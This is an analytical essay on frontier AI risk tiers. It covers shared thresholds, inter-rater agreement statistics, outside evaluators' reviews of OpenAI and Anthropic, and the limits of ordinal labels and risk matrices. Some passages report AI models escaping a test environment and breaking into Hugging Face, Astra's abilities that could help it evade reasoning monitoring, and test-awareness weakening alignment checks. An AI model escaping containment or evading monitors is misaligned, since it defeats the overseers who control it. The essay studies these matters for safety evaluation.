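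Anterola and colleagues argue for mandatory minimum thresholds shared by all companies, though any company could set stricter ones. Outsiders could then check whether a model had crossed a threshold, which is difficult when companies rely on private tests. A common minimum would also reduce the pressure to weaken safeguards. If one company uses a high threshold and releases its model sooner, rivals that keep a lower one lose customers.

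Comparability matters more because OpenAI and Anthropic have policies that depend on their rivals' models. OpenAI's rule for relaxing its safeguards depends on a rival releasing a High or Critical system, but no rival uses OpenAI's scale. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if necessary when it has clear evidence that it is ahead of its competitors, but it expects that it will often lack the information to know whether it is ahead. Shared measurements would make both rules easier to apply.

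Common thresholds are more practical in some domains than in others. In cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues found enough overlap for a threshold at roughly OpenAI's High level, but not at its Critical level, for which neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic had an equivalent. For AI research, they proposed a threshold based on the rate of AI progress, which would cover the language of all three companies. In biology, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical threshold.

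One objection to a shared threshold is that it can spread one mistake to every company. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and each company has a 20% chance of choosing a threshold that misses the danger. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if they choose independently, but 20% if they share one threshold.

An attacker needs only one poorly protected model. If three companies set their thresholds independently and each has a 20% chance of missing a danger, the chance that at least one misses it is 49% (1 − 0.8³). With a shared threshold of the same quality, the chance is 20%. Independent thresholds therefore help only if someone notices when companies disagree and investigates. That rarely happens when the companies' definitions are so different that disagreement is expected.

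A stronger objection is that common thresholds could preserve bad tests. Anthropic has long tested whether models can design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos Preview did worse on this test than two older, generally weaker models, and Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic now doubts that the results show whether the designs would work and plans to drop the test. If regulators had written the test into a common threshold, every company might still be using it to show that its models were safe.

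Companies can also correct their own definitions quickly. While assessing Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic noticed that its threshold for novel weapons, read literally, covered many existing models because they made expert teams more productive in general. It replaced the wording seven weeks later. An international standard would probably take much longer to change, and it might prevent some experiments, such as Anthropic's move from fixed tests towards broader safety arguments.

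Companies also release models in different ways, and the same model is riskier if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards than if only vetted organisations can use it. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying expected harm by a number for the type of release. Public access through the company's servers is set at 1, restricted access would score lower, and downloadable weights could score higher. The idea is sound, but they chose the numbers themselves and consider this the least well-supported part of their risk model. A simpler approach would be for companies to use the same capability thresholds and vary the required safeguards by type of release.

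Anthropic favours a different kind of harmonisation, in which third parties would decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough, and countries would align their standards of evidence. Companies could still choose their own tests, but the outcome would depend heavily on whether reviewers reached the same conclusions from the same evidence.

In the meantime, companies could classify their models on one another's scales. Anthropic already has most of the evidence it would need to assess Mythos 5.1 against OpenAI's definition of Critical, and OpenAI could assess Astra against Anthropic's weapons thresholds. This would take little work, and companies could keep their own frameworks. They could still weaken their thresholds, but a weak threshold would be much easier to spot.

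## Do outside evaluators agree with the companies and with one another?

Nobody seems to have published a study in which independent assessors assign a framework's tiers to the same set of models, so the agreement between assessors is unknown. However, outside evaluators have tested many of the models, METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's reasoning, and critics have argued publicly with OpenAI about what its tiers mean. Researchers have also measured agreement on similar rating tasks.

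### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two assessors, A and B, rate the same 20 models as Below (that is, below High), High or Critical. The numbers are invented.

| | B says Below | B says High | B says Critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A says Below | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| A says High | 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| A says Critical | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 |

A and B agree on 7 + 6 + 1 = 14 models, or 70%. But they would agree on some models even if they assigned their labels at random. A calls 40% of the models Below and B calls 50% Below, so by chance both would choose Below for 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of models. The same calculation gives 20% for High and 1% for Critical, for a total chance agreement of 41%.

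Cohen's kappa measures how far the assessors get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) = 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Plain kappa counts a disagreement between Below and Critical as no worse than one between Below and High. Weighted kappa takes the size of the gap into account. In the linear version, the analyst counts how many tiers apart the two ratings are and averages this over all the models:

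weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed gap / average gap expected by chance) = 1 − (0.30 / 0.68) = 0.56

The result is higher because A and B never differ by more than one tier. Linear weights treat the step from Below to High as equal to the step from High to Critical, which is the analyst's assumption because the tiers have no defined distances between them.

Cohen's kappa, weighted or not, is for two assessors who both rate every model. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of assessors, even if some of them skip some models:

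alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The analyst finds the disagreement expected by chance by pooling all 40 ratings and pairing them at random. If every disagreement counts equally, alpha is 1 − (0.30 / 0.60) = 0.50. The ordinal version counts wider gaps more heavily, depending on how many of the ratings lie between the two tiers, and gives 0.66. Researchers should choose their statistic before they see the ratings, because the same 20 pairs can produce values from 0.49 to 0.66.

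Caban recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 for scores used to decide whether a company deploys a system or complies with a rule. A and B fall below this cut-off on every version, although any such cut-off is partly a convention. Twenty models are also too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.49 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.83.

A single figure can also obscure disagreement at the top of the scale. The two assessors agreed on only one of the three models that at least one of them called Critical.

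### When almost no model is Critical

In the next example, two assessors decide only whether each of 20 models is Critical. Almost none are Critical in one set of models, and half are in the other.

| | Few Critical models | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Neither assessor says Critical | 18 | 9 |
| Only A says Critical | 1 | 1 |
| Only B says Critical | 1 | 1 |
| Both say Critical | 0 | 9 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
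| Chance agreement | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |

The assessors agree on 90% of the models in both sets, but kappa is excellent in one and slightly worse than chance in the other. If each assessor rates only one model in 20 as Critical, they will agree on nearly all the others regardless of their skill. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem.

OpenAI rated no model Critical in any domain until September 2026, so a study of every model it had released by then would have looked like the left-hand column. High raw agreement would mostly have shown that assessors can recognise ordinary models, and a low kappa might have meant only that the sample contained too few dangerous ones.

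Some indices depend less on prevalence. One by the statistician Kilem Gwet would give the left-hand column a high score, 0.89, even though the assessors in that column didn't agree on a single Critical model. The safest practice is to publish the whole table of ratings and report agreement on the top tier separately.

### Did Irregular contradict OpenAI about Astra?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes findings from several outside evaluators, but none of those findings includes a risk tier, so readers have to work out whether they support OpenAI's ratings.

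Irregular's results seem to conflict with Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires attacks on many "hardened" systems. OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra failed all seven challenges in Irregular's "Elite" category. But OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

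The findings don't necessarily conflict. "Fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than "hardened", and OpenAI doesn't give Irregular's definition. The conditions also differed. Astra had web access in OpenAI's trials but no public internet access in Irregular's, and OpenAI doesn't report how long Irregular gave it for each target. Seven failures are also weak evidence. If the Elite challenges are a random sample of very hard targets, Astra's true success rate could still be as high as 41%.

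Irregular's other results fit a high rating. On FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's attacks used zero-day flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw would let someone read and change any data in a widely used database system without logging in.

Still, an assessor who had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have chosen High, and one who had seen OpenAI's browser trial could reasonably have chosen Critical. They would disagree because they had seen different evidence, and might agree once they shared it. Irregular could resolve much of this disagreement by stating whether the browser and operating system in OpenAI's trials count as fully hardened by its own standard.

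### SecureBio and UK AISI on Astra

OpenAI and SecureBio ran the same virology troubleshooting test on Astra, so their scores can be compared fairly directly. SecureBio measured 57.8% after excluding the questions Astra refused. OpenAI's published scores imply about 60% by the same method. The gap is small, particularly since SecureBio tested a pre-release version. Both scores are far above OpenAI's indicative threshold.

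Evaluators can agree on a model's scores much more easily than on its tier. SecureBio found that Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens and six points worse on another benchmark. But on a protein-design task, Astra was the first model SecureBio had tested to produce usable designs within the time and computing limits. It also gave the first answer to receive full marks on a test of evading DNA-order screening, though SecureBio's experts weren't sure the answer would work in practice. One assessor might conclude from these results that Astra is High and well short of Critical, while another might give more weight to the design results and want further tests before ruling out Critical.

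UK AISI studied how well people can monitor Astra, which matters more for the safeguards than for the tier. When solving mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. (A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.) Astra also followed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. UK AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra succeeds in doing so.

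OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion from its own tests, so the two agree on the direction of the change. UK AISI had little time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. It also found that in long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. When an outside evaluator doesn't contradict a company, it may be because the evaluator couldn't run the tests that might have.

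### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments as well as its models. In March 2026 it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026), but it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It also suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had made Anthropic's alignment assessment less likely to detect misalignment. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

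METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) follows the same pattern. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with four of the five main claims it identified in that argument, but was uncertain about the fifth, that the risk must be low if the model can't fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress dramatically while humans still set the overall direction.

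METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. It was persuaded partly by its own tests and by months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Agreement of this kind is weak evidence of reliability because the two organisations had different evidence, and some of METR's didn't exist when Anthropic made its assessment. They might well disagree about a new model with no public record.

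Anthropic's main evidence was an internal survey, which also serves as a small test of agreement between assessors. Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven chose the lowest option, "Unlikely", and five initially gave other answers. Two randomly chosen respondents would therefore have given the same answer at most 54% of the time (65 of the 120 possible pairs), even though all 16 worked at the same company and had access to the model.

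Anthropic then contacted the five. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this person as a no. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the near-unanimous final result doesn't show independent agreement.

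The options also hid disagreement. "Unlikely" covered every probability below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and another who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

In November, METR came closer to disagreeing with Anthropic about a threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Although METR did not conclude that they had crossed it, a plausible crossing would be enough under a precautionary rule to treat the models as above the threshold.

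METR had far more access for this review, including extensive private data, but outsiders can't check how it weighed the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Sharing evidence may therefore not be enough to make assessors agree.

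Companies' short accounts of outside testing can suggest more agreement than there is, because an evaluator's findings can be consistent with a company's risk classification even if the evaluator never checked it. In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with its own view that the risk from automated AI research was low. Three weeks later, in a summary of its tests of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) said it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

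Some outside reviews also have limited independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could veto publication. It could also veto METR's earlier review of automated research. Anthropic let both reviews appear without redactions, and it could redact the November reviews but not veto them. But if any company used a veto to block unfavourable reviews, the published ones would overstate the agreement.

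### One assessor for many companies

Outsiders can also apply one scale to several companies' models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closer to assigning tiers. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it sorted models from many companies into green, yellow and red zones for each type of risk, and put none in red. In biology and chemistry, it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models. This finding resembles the precautionary ratings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their own models that year, but the zones don't correspond exactly to any company's tiers, so the agreement is only loose.

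Using the same assessor for different companies makes comparisons between them fairer because the definitions stay the same. But with only one assessor, nobody can tell whether a second would have put the models in the same zones.

### What did High require for GPT-5.3-Codex?

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, it was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, so it needed additional safeguards. OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests and sent high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

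The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of leaving out another safeguard required at the High tier, protection against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). If the accusation was right, OpenAI might have broken its own framework and therefore California law.

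OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It interprets the framework as requiring the extra protection only if a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous.

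Everyone in this dispute accepted that the model belonged in the High tier, but they disagreed about what OpenAI had to do. A study that measured agreement only on tier labels would have found perfect agreement.

The dispute was also about the burden of proof. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't show that the model lacked it. OpenAI waived the safeguard because the model had not demonstrated this autonomy. If it had applied its precautionary rule for tiers to autonomy as well, it might have kept the safeguard.

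### The Hugging Face breach

In July, outsiders and OpenAI could apply the same definition to the same models, after GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. For *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) asked several people outside the company whether this met the definition of Critical. Calvin thought at least one model appeared to meet it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the definition suggested the same. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought OpenAI had a lot to explain if it disagreed.

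OpenAI had rated Sol High. When Fortune asked whether the models were Critical, the company didn't answer and said it was conducting a review. Johnston acknowledged there was room for dispute, because the definition covers zero-day exploits "of all severity levels". The models had used previously unknown flaws, but perhaps not the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

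OpenAI announced two weeks later that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra. It based that decision on other tests, so the announcement doesn't prove the critics right about the models in the breach. Three similar opinions also don't measure agreement among evaluators. The three critics work for organisations that campaign on AI policy or monitor AI companies, and they were reacting to a dramatic incident with little access to technical records. But the episode shows that informed readers could apply OpenAI's published wording to a real case and reach a different answer from OpenAI's published rating.

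### How well do assessors agree on similar tasks?

Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 don't report any measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share may be different in the field as a whole.

Expertise and a shared rubric don't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same rubric to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight factors, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum acceptable level.

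The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most damage. On one factor their agreement was worse than chance, with an alpha of −0.20. In interviews they described different approaches. One put safety first, for example, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged. More raters would make the average steadier but wouldn't remove such differences.

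This finding applies only partly to risk tiers. Tier assessors also have to judge how much risk is acceptable, and their different philosophies may lead them to interpret words like "meaningful" differently. But they have test scores, expert thresholds and weeks of discussion, whereas the psychiatrists judged short texts one at a time. Agreement on tiers is therefore probably higher than an ICC of 0.30, at least for models far from a threshold.

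A closer comparison comes from software security, where professionals use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of software flaws on a scale whose labels include High and Critical. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder and colleagues asked CVSS users to score a set of common flaws. When 59 of them rescored the same flaws later, 68% gave a different severity rating. One person's ratings can therefore change over time even under a detailed public standard. Companies assign tiers in groups, which should even out some of this variation, but a group can also follow its most senior member.

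*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tested a scale structured like risk tiers. It has eight levels of engineering maturity for AI agents, and fixed rules turn ratings of 40 capabilities into a level. AI models judged 30 public agents from their code and documentation. Judging the same evidence again gave the same result for 27 of the 30, but only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same when the models saw different evidence about an agent.

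The agreement in 27 out of 30 cases is less impressive than it looks. Of the original results, 29 fell into just two groups, "one stripe" and "undecided", so chance alone would produce agreement in nearly half the cases. The judges were also AI models from a single family, which probably agree with one another more than human experts from rival organisations would. The contrast between the two results is more useful than either figure, because it suggests that what goes into an evidence file could affect a tier more than who reads it.

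Assessors can also agree closely and all be wrong. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), three AI models from different companies graded the harm done by hijacked AI agents on a seven-level scale. Their ordinal alpha was 0.91, well above Caban's standard for high-stakes decisions, though half the sample was harmless cases that were easy to agree on. All three models rated every top-level case two levels too low, because the top level was for chains of increasingly harmful actions and they graded only the worst single action. A panel of tier assessors could make the same mistake if it judged each test result separately and overlooked what a model could do by combining its abilities.

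Better criteria can help evaluators agree. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, had AI models rate conversations about emotional support. Differences between judges were about 15 times as large as the differences between one judge's repeated ratings. When the team rewrote the criteria so that judges could count specific features, the spread between strong judges fell by 85%. Emotional support is very different from cyberattacks, but the remedy would be easy to try. OpenAI could, for instance, replace "many hardened real-world critical systems" with a number of systems and a list of required defences. The risk is that assessors would then agree on a count that is a poor measure of danger.

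### A study that would measure agreement on tiers

Researchers could measure agreement on tiers directly by having two assessors assign tiers from the same evidence files, each with the test results, expert reports and limitations for one model in one domain. They would need about 100 files to estimate a kappa near 0.5 with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15 on either side. One model can supply a file for each domain, and companies test several versions of a model before release, so the study wouldn't need 100 different frontier models.

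The researchers could also make altered copies of real files. For example, they could give some assessors a copy of the Astra file with OpenAI's browser trial and others a copy without it, then measure how much that one piece of evidence changes the tier.

About half the files should be borderline cases, chosen by people who take no further part in the study. The rest should be clear cases at each level, including the top one. This would avoid the prevalence problem, but agreement would probably be lower on such a sample than on the models companies ordinarily release, so the researchers should report results for the borderline and clear cases separately.

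Assessors should come from several companies, government institutes and independent labs. The researchers would hide from them the names of the model and developer, the date and the tier the company chose. Some assessors would still recognise a famous result, so the researchers should ask them all to guess the model and check whether correct guesses affected the ratings. This would also help show whether employees are more lenient towards their own company's models.

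Each assessor would read the same written definition and choose a tier alone, before any discussion. They would also record which clause of the definition the model meets, whether the evidence demonstrates this or only fails to rule it out, and how probable they think it is that the model has crossed the threshold. The probability matters because people who choose the same option can have very different beliefs, as Anthropic's survey shows. Assessors should then list the safeguards that the tier requires, because the parties to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute agreed on the tier but disagreed about which safeguards it required.

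After the individual ratings, groups of assessors could discuss the files and rate them again, as a company's safety committee would. If the groups rated the same file differently, discussion would have produced consensus within each group without making the tiers more reliable. The researchers should also give the assessors some of the same files a few months later, to see how often they contradict their earlier ratings.

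Giving assessors access to the most informative files would be the hardest part, because those files contain commercial secrets and details that could help an attacker. Assessors would probably have to read them in a secure facility run by a government institute. Companies would have to give up any veto over the results, but they could still redact dangerous details as long as every assessor saw the same version of each file.

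Several teams should also run their own tests on a smaller set of models and assign tiers from the results. If assessors agreed on the shared files but the testing teams did not, companies would need to standardise their tests. If assessors disagreed even about the shared files, better tests wouldn't be enough, and companies would have to rewrite their tier definitions.

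## What can be inferred from an ordinal label?

Even if every assessor gave a model the same tier, readers could still draw unsupported conclusions from that tier. They might average a company's tiers, for example, or assume that Critical is about twice as bad as High. Whether either is valid depends on what kind of scale the tiers form.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) proposed the standard classification of measurement scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. Its four types differ in how freely someone could replace the values with other numbers without losing information.

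| Scale | Permitted relabelling | Everyday example | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any, if different things keep different labels | Numbers on football shirts | Domains such as biology and cybersecurity |
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Below High, High, Critical |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | A model's release date |
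| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | Hours a model needs to break into a browser |

Stevens held that a statistic is appropriate for a scale only if it remains valid under every permitted relabelling. Later measurement theorists extended this to statements, calling one meaningful if no permitted relabelling changes whether it is true. For example, "20°C is warmer than 10°C" is meaningful, but "20°C is twice as warm as 10°C" is not, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

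Suppose one developer has two models rated High, and another has one model below High and one rated Critical. Comparing their averages requires turning the labels into numbers, and any numbers that increase with the tier are allowed.

| Numbers for Below, High and Critical | Average for High and High | Average for Below and Critical | Which developer looks riskier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
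| 0, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 | The one with two High models |
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 | 5 | The one with a Critical model |

Nothing in the labels favors any of these codings over the others, so there is no answer to which developer has the higher average or how much worse Critical is than High. Critical is coded as twice as bad as High in the top row, a third worse in the middle row and ten times as bad in the bottom row.

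Some comparisons hold under every coding. A developer with one High and one Critical model always has a higher average than a developer with one Below and one High model, because its lower-rated model is rated above the other developer's lower-rated model, and the same is true of their higher-rated models. The median tier also doesn't depend on the coding when there is a single middle value. For example, if a company's five models are Below, Below, High, High and Critical, the median is High.

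### What Stevens's critics rescue

Stevens was not strict about his rule against averaging ordinal data. He admitted that psychologists often did it and got useful results, and he thought a ban would probably serve no good purpose. He warned only that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

*On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953) makes the most famous argument against the rule, in the form of a humorous story. A professor sells football shirt numbers from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that their 1,600 numbers are too low, so the professor consults a statistician. The numbers in the machine average 54.3, and the freshmen's average 50.3. The statistician calculates that a random sample would be that far off less than 1% of the time and concludes that someone has probably tampered with the machine. The professor objects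 that shirt numbers can't be averaged because they are only names. The statistician replies that the calculation works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

*A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) argues that the story doesn't refute Stevens. The shirt numbers only name the players, but the statistician's conclusion is about the machine. The average measures, on an interval scale, how biased the machine is towards low numbers.

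Suppose researchers divide evidence files at random between two panels that assign risk tiers, and want to know whether one panel is more lenient. They could code the tiers 0, 1 and 2, calculate the gap between the panels' averages, and shuffle the files between panels thousands of times to see how often chance produces a gap that large. The test is valid for any coding they choose in advance, although some codings would detect leniency more easily. A large gap would be evidence that the panels apply different standards, but it wouldn't show how much more danger the lenient panel tolerates.

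Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object more broadly that a scale's type depends on the question and on what else the analyst knows. They describe a reception where the winning raffle ticket was number 126. One guest correctly treated the number as a name when she checked it against her own ticket, and as a count when she then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room.

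But the guest could treat the number as a count only because the organisers had handed out tickets in order, starting from 1. Companies provide no comparable information about how far apart their tiers are. Velleman and Wilkinson also cite the statistician John Tukey, who thought it wasteful to treat measurements as merely ordinal just because the instrument has small errors. That is a good argument for a slightly faulty thermometer, but it doesn't help much with tiers, because Critical might be twice or a thousand times as dangerous as High.

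The critics do show that averaging tiers isn't always a mistake. An analyst who averages them should state the assumed spacing between tiers and check whether other plausible spacings change the conclusion, as they do for the two developers above.

### How much does a label leave out?

Suppose a company's High tier covers models that would cause between 1 and 100 units of harm a year. A model that would cause 1.1 units is rated High and one that would cause 0.9 is not, although the first is only 22% more harmful. A model that would cause 90 units is also rated High, although it is about 80 times as harmful as the one at 1.1.

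Someone who tracked only the labels would notice if the harm a model causes rose from 0.9 to 1.1 units, but not if it rose from 1.1 to 90. Counting the models with each label would also mislead them, because ten models at 1.1 cause 11 units of harm in total, much less than a single model at 90.

Other industries have the same problem. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, from the petroleum engineering journal JPT, gives the example of a scale that labels every loss above $20 million "catastrophic". A loss of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil-well blowout cost BP, would get the same label as one about 2,500 times smaller.

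Labels lose the most information in the top tier, because it has no upper limit. OpenAI has already rated GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cybersecurity, and the label doesn't show which of them is most capable at hacking. A future model far more capable than all three would also be rated Critical.

A company could add more tiers. With an extra boundary at 10, the models at 1.1 and 90 would get different labels, and models between 1 and 100 that share a tier would differ in harm by at most a factor of ten. But each new boundary is another place where small chance variations in test results can change a model's tier.

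### Is High in biology the same as High in cybersecurity?

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in both biology and cybersecurity, but that doesn't mean the model is equally dangerous in both. Each domain has its own ordinal scale, so someone could relabel High as 3 in biology and 30 in cybersecurity without changing the order of the tiers in either.

OpenAI's definitions partly link ratings across domains. High always means a significant increase in the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI defines severe harm the same way in every domain, with one threshold for casualties and another for financial damage. High ratings for biological and cyber risk therefore refer to outcomes of roughly similar gravity, if one accepts the two thresholds as equivalent. The ratings don't show how likely those outcomes are. If one model added one percentage point to the yearly chance of a severe biological attack, and another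 added ten points to the chance of a severe cyberattack, an assessor might call both increases significant.

Ratings from different domains can't be added up, so three High ratings don't amount to one Critical. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes a similar warning from an international standard that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one.

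Even within one domain, the tiers may not put models in a single order of ability if a definition contains the word "or". For example, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical tier in biology by excelling at either advising experts or operating a laboratory. If both abilities could be scored from 0 to 10 and the threshold for Critical were 8 in either, a model scoring 8 and 0 would be Critical, but one scoring 7 in both would not.

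| Model | Scientific advice | Laboratory operation | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | Critical |
| B | 1 | 8 | Critical |
| C | 7 | 7 | High |

Neither A nor B is more capable overall, because each is far ahead of the other in one ability. C is in a lower tier than both, yet it is much better than A in the laboratory and much better than B at giving advice. C may also be the most dangerous of the three if an attacker needs both abilities. A reader can infer that a Critical model is better than every High model in at least one of the two abilities, but not which ability.

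The tiers may not be cumulative either. In biology, High concerns help for novices, while the first route to Critical concerns help for experts. A specialised design tool might help an expert create a new pathogen but be useless to a novice, in which case it would meet the definition of Critical but not of High. OpenAI could reasonably still rank it above a High model because it judged the danger to be worse, but the higher rank wouldn't mean that the tool could do everything a High model can.

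### What is wrong with risk matrices?

Researchers have studied the problems of ordinal labels most closely in risk matrices, which are grids with frequency on one axis, severity on the other, and a rating such as Low, Medium or High in each cell. Risk matrices are popular in fields from highway construction to counterterrorism. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

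A matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the ten-pound spill would get the higher risk rating. But the first leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel as the second.

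Cox also showed that a matrix can be worse than guessing. As Vatanpour and colleagues describe it, Cox's example uses a two-by-two grid. A hazard is Low if its frequency and severity are both low, Medium if one of them is high, and High if both are. Frequency and severity always add up to the same number, so more frequent hazards are milder. In the following version, both run from 0 to 1, values of 0.5 or more count as high, and the total is always 0.75.

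| Frequency | Severity | Matrix rating | Actual risk (frequency × severity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Both Low hazards are riskier than all three Medium ones. The same would be true of any other hazards with these settings, because the risk is always above 0.125 for a Low hazard and at most 0.125 for a Medium one. Using the matrix to pick the riskier of a Low and a Medium hazard would therefore always give the wrong answer, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

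The matrix fails here because frequency and severity are negatively correlated. If they were always equal, every hazard would be either Low or High, and every High hazard would be riskier than every Low one. But negative correlation is common in practice, partly because people work hardest to prevent the most severe accidents.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that the underlying problem is geometric. On a graph of frequency against severity, hazards of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, since a rarer hazard has to be more severe to be equally risky. A risk matrix divides this graph into cells with horizontal and vertical edges. When a curve of equal risk crosses the edge between two cells, part of the lower-rated cell lies above the curve and part of the higher-rated cell lies below it. Some hazards near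 that edge will therefore be rated lower than less risky ones.

A designer can limit ranking errors by making sure that cells with the highest rating never share an edge with cells with the lowest, which requires at least three ratings. Cox also required that a small change not move a hazard straight from the lowest rating to the highest, and that hazards of equal risk get the same rating as far as possible. With three ratings, only one arrangement of a three-by-three grid meets all these conditions. The left column and bottom row get the lowest rating, the top right corner gets the highest, and the other cells get the middle one.

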